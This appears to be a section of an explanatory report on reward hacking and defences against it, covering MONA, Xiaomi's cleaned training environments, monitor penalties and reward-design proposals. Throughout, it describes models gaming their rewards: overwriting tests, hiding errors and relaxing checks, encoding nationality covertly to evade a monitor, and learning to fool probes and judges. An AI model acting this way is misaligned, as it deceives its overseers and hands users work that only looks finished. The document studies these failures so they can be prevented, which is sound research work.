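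Another experiment used invented loan applications in which the applicant's nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The model first summarized each application without the nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, so the same finances looked worse for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality.

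In the programming experiment, MONA improved the intended result. However, it is expected to miss good plans that no overseer would recognize as good. The researchers give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later judged it brilliant, so an overseer rating each move in advance would probably have rated it poorly. The researchers didn't measure how much performance MONA loses by missing such plans. In 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA yet, because the AI systems of the time posed limited risks.

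It is hard to reduce this loss of capability without bringing the hacking back. An overseer with poor foresight could try out the rest of the task and rate each step by the result. When the researchers did this in the loan experiment, with a frozen model making the final decisions, the model in training learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen one. In a small grid world, looking further ahead during training helped the agent cope with inaccurate approval, but looking too far ahead taught it to block a camera and collect extra reward.

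MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. A model can still write a program that recognizes the expected tests and prints stored answers. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge, and these steps may need to get smaller as systems become more capable.

### Cleaning the environment

Developers can also let an agent learn from long-term results while removing the loopholes it might exploit. Xiaomi found that its model, when assigned to repair a known bug in public software, sometimes looked for the published repair. Given a bug in the testing tool pytest, for example, it installed a newer version and read the corrected code.

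Xiaomi restricted network access and deleted build logs, cached files and later code history that could reveal an answer. A separate "hack agent" then tried to cheat in the cleaned environments. It found many exploits that had not come up in training, and Xiaomi repeated the cleaning and testing until the agent could find no more. Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi had also trained the model on examples in which it noticed and corrected its own hacking.

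During reinforcement learning, regular audits looked for new exploits. On many coding tasks, a grading agent also compared attempts at the same problem and set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. The share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout the training of both models, but each training step used about 25,000 attempts, so even 1 percent would be 250 hacks per step. The measured share also excludes any hacks the checks missed.

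All grading took 12.7 percent of the larger model's $2.6 million reinforcement learning budget, or about $330,000. Much of this paid for judging the quality of honest work, which developers would want anyway. The figure doesn't show the cost of cleaning the environments.

Xiaomi reports no loss of capability from these protections. The larger model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6 during training. But Xiaomi doesn't report a matching run without them, so the protections may still have slowed the model's progress. Restricting network access, for instance, also prevents a model from practising legitimate research online.

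A partial comparison suggests that some of the protection helped. Xiaomi trained its smaller model on code with and without the grading agent. The model kept improving through step 52 when the agent was used. Without the agent, the model's attempts grew so long that many hit the length limit, and it increasingly used workarounds such as hiding errors and relaxing checks. But the agent also rewarded better solutions, so the benefit may not have come from catching hacks.

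### Penalizing what a monitor catches

Cleaning deals only with exploits that someone has found. Wong and colleagues tested a monitor that looks for hacks during training and penalizes them. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in three environments with loopholes. The model could overwrite the tests in a programming task, agree with a patient's mistaken diagnosis in a medical chat, or invent facts to make a biography more detailed.

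The monitors were either "probes", small classifiers that read the model's internal activity, or "judges", larger language models that read its answer. On the programming task, simple penalties based on either kind of monitor failed to prevent hacking in most runs. The resulting models also did worse at the real task than a model trained without the loophole.

Training against the monitors taught the model to evade them. Among programs that overwrote the tests, the share that included an explanation after the code rose from 5 percent without monitoring to 29 percent with a judge. Such explanations made the judge slightly less accurate. When the monitor was a probe, the model first found hacks that the probe didn't recognize, then changed its internal activity in a way that made the probe even less accurate.

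A monitor needn't be perfect if its mistakes are random. In the programming task, a hack earned 3.5 points. With a monitor that was right 90 percent of the time and a penalty of 3, it averaged

`3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8`

An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 if it solved the problem, which happened about 35 percent of the time. Allowing for a 10 percent chance of a mistaken penalty, it averaged

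`0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25`

Honest work therefore earned more reward than hacking. By the same calculation, the monitor has to be right at least 82.5 percent of the time for this to hold. If honest attempts succeeded half the time, 75 percent would be enough, which helps explain why easier problems reduced hacking. Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy because their errors follow patterns that a model can learn to exploit.

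Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, but when Wong and colleagues doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers.

A more careful design did better. In the medical and biography tasks, Wong and colleagues made the monitors flag more answers and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge and discarded answers flagged by the probe instead of penalizing them.

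In the medical chat, the improved judge cut hacking by 23.2 percentage points compared with no monitor, with no loss of performance. The improved probe cut hacking by 22.4 points and performance by 1.2. In the biography task, the judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe cut it by only 9.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method completely removed hacking without affecting performance. The medical result seems to come close, but the judge only reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. That level probably wasn't zero, since the model sometimes gave in to patients even before training. All these results come from one small model and loopholes the researchers already knew about.

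### Letting users adjust the reward

In 2025 the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a reward that people could correct as the agent learned. Byrnes quotes and criticizes their proposal in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

Silver and Sutton expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience, with rewards based on things anyone can measure, such as heart rate, profit or exam results. A neural network would choose and combine these measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone learning Spanish, it might use their exam results. The agent would maximize the measured quantities, while a second process used the user's feedback to adjust the network towards the combination that satisfied them best. A little human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

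Silver applies this to the thought experiment of an AI system that covers the world in paperclips because someone asked it to make as many as possible. A system that responded to signs of human distress would change its mix of rewards once its paperclips began to upset people. Silver says making this safe will need an enormous amount of research.

Byrnes objects that a capable agent could game any of the measurements. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. Choosing cleverly among a hundred measurements doesn't help if maximizing every combination of them leads to something bad. The user's satisfaction is another measurement, which the agent could raise by pressuring the user. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, such a learning process is riggable, because the agent can influence which reward function it ends up with.

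Byrnes agrees that feedback works well today. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. This fails once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. Byrnes's objection is strongest for agents that plan well and pursue their reward. For weaker agents, Silver and Sutton's proposal could correct mistakes that a fixed reward would make permanent.

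The two sides agree that agents will need long-term plans that people don't fully understand. Silver and Sutton see such plans as a benefit, while MONA is designed to prevent those that no overseer can judge. Byrnes thinks that MONA would limit agents too much, and that the same creativity makes agents both more capable and more dangerous.

### Rewarding thoughts as well as actions

Byrnes's own approach is to change what the reward depends on. Byrnes notes in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying, because an agent loses reward only for lies that somebody or something detects. Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on outward behaviour and the state of the world "behaviorist", and expects them to teach a capable agent to misbehave whenever it can avoid detection.

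Human rewards seem to depend on thoughts too. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of a person who sees a big spider and then closes their eyes. The person stays afraid because they still believe a spider is nearby. People can also feel pride just by imagining that someone they admire approves of them.

Byrnes also imagines an all-powerful being who offers Byrnes a small bubble tea in exchange for letting it destroy a planet of happy aliens, and promises that nobody will ever know. Byrnes would refuse, as most people would, although refusing brings no outward benefit.

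Designers could try something similar by basing the agent's reward partly on its internal activity. Planning a deception could then reduce the agent's reward even if the deception would have worked. The other protections mostly judge what an agent does, and this would address that weakness.

The probes Wong and colleagues used are a crude version of this idea, and the model learned to change its internal activity to evade them. Discarding flagged attempts prevented that change, but the model still learned hacks that the probes had never detected. These results don't rule out Byrnes's approach, since the human brain may use a much better method. But Byrnes says nobody yet knows how the relevant part of the brain's reward system works, and doesn't claim to have a design that would make an AI system safe.

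Byrnes also considers limiting how far training adjusts an agent's desires, so that they don't fit every error in the reward function. Stopping the adjustment at a fixed time would be too crude. More selective limits might help, but the agent's desires could then depend heavily on what it happened to experience early on, and it might apply them badly in new situations.

### Whether progress requires solving reward hacking

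Reward hacking can limit an agent's ability, even if it is also a by-product of ability, as the argument for a conflict assumes. An agent that earns its reward by cheating doesn't learn to do the task. A participant in the discussion of Byrnes's essay on Silver and Sutton suggests that developers may have to solve much of reward hacking before they can build extremely capable systems. If so, developers would gain some of the tools for making those systems safe while making them more capable.

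Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent reward hacking. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that hacking makes models less useful and slows the expansion of reinforcement learning, so companies may solve many kinds of it without outside help. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the most capable models, had the lowest cheating rate, which is consistent with the idea that capability and good behaviour can improve together.

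More capability isn't enough by itself to prevent hacking, because a model can understand a task and still cheat on it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test with a hacking rate of 80 percent under the original prompt. The rate was the same with an instruction not to cheat, and 95 percent with an instruction to use only the methods that the task's designer likely intended. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes recent models as pursuing something like apparent success, and attributes this mainly to poor incentives in reinforcement learning. On that view, developers have to fix the training as well as build more capable models.

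The main reply is that developers have a reason to fix only the hacks that they or their customers notice. Byrnes expects companies to correct flagrant lying and cheating without any new ideas, because they can penalize dishonesty as easily as they reward correct answers. But a hack that nobody notices doesn't make a product harder to sell. People will discover some hacks later, when software fails or customers complain, but they may never discover others, especially if the damage is slow or falls on people who don't use the product.

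In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Redwood Research expects developers to notice misbehaviour at first, but warns that it may never look serious enough to make them much more cautious. It also describes "Potemkin work", in which a system does well only where others can easily check the result. Such a system could be very good at speeding up a program but of little help with an open question about safety. Redwood Research expects such careless work to hurt safety research more than capabilities development.
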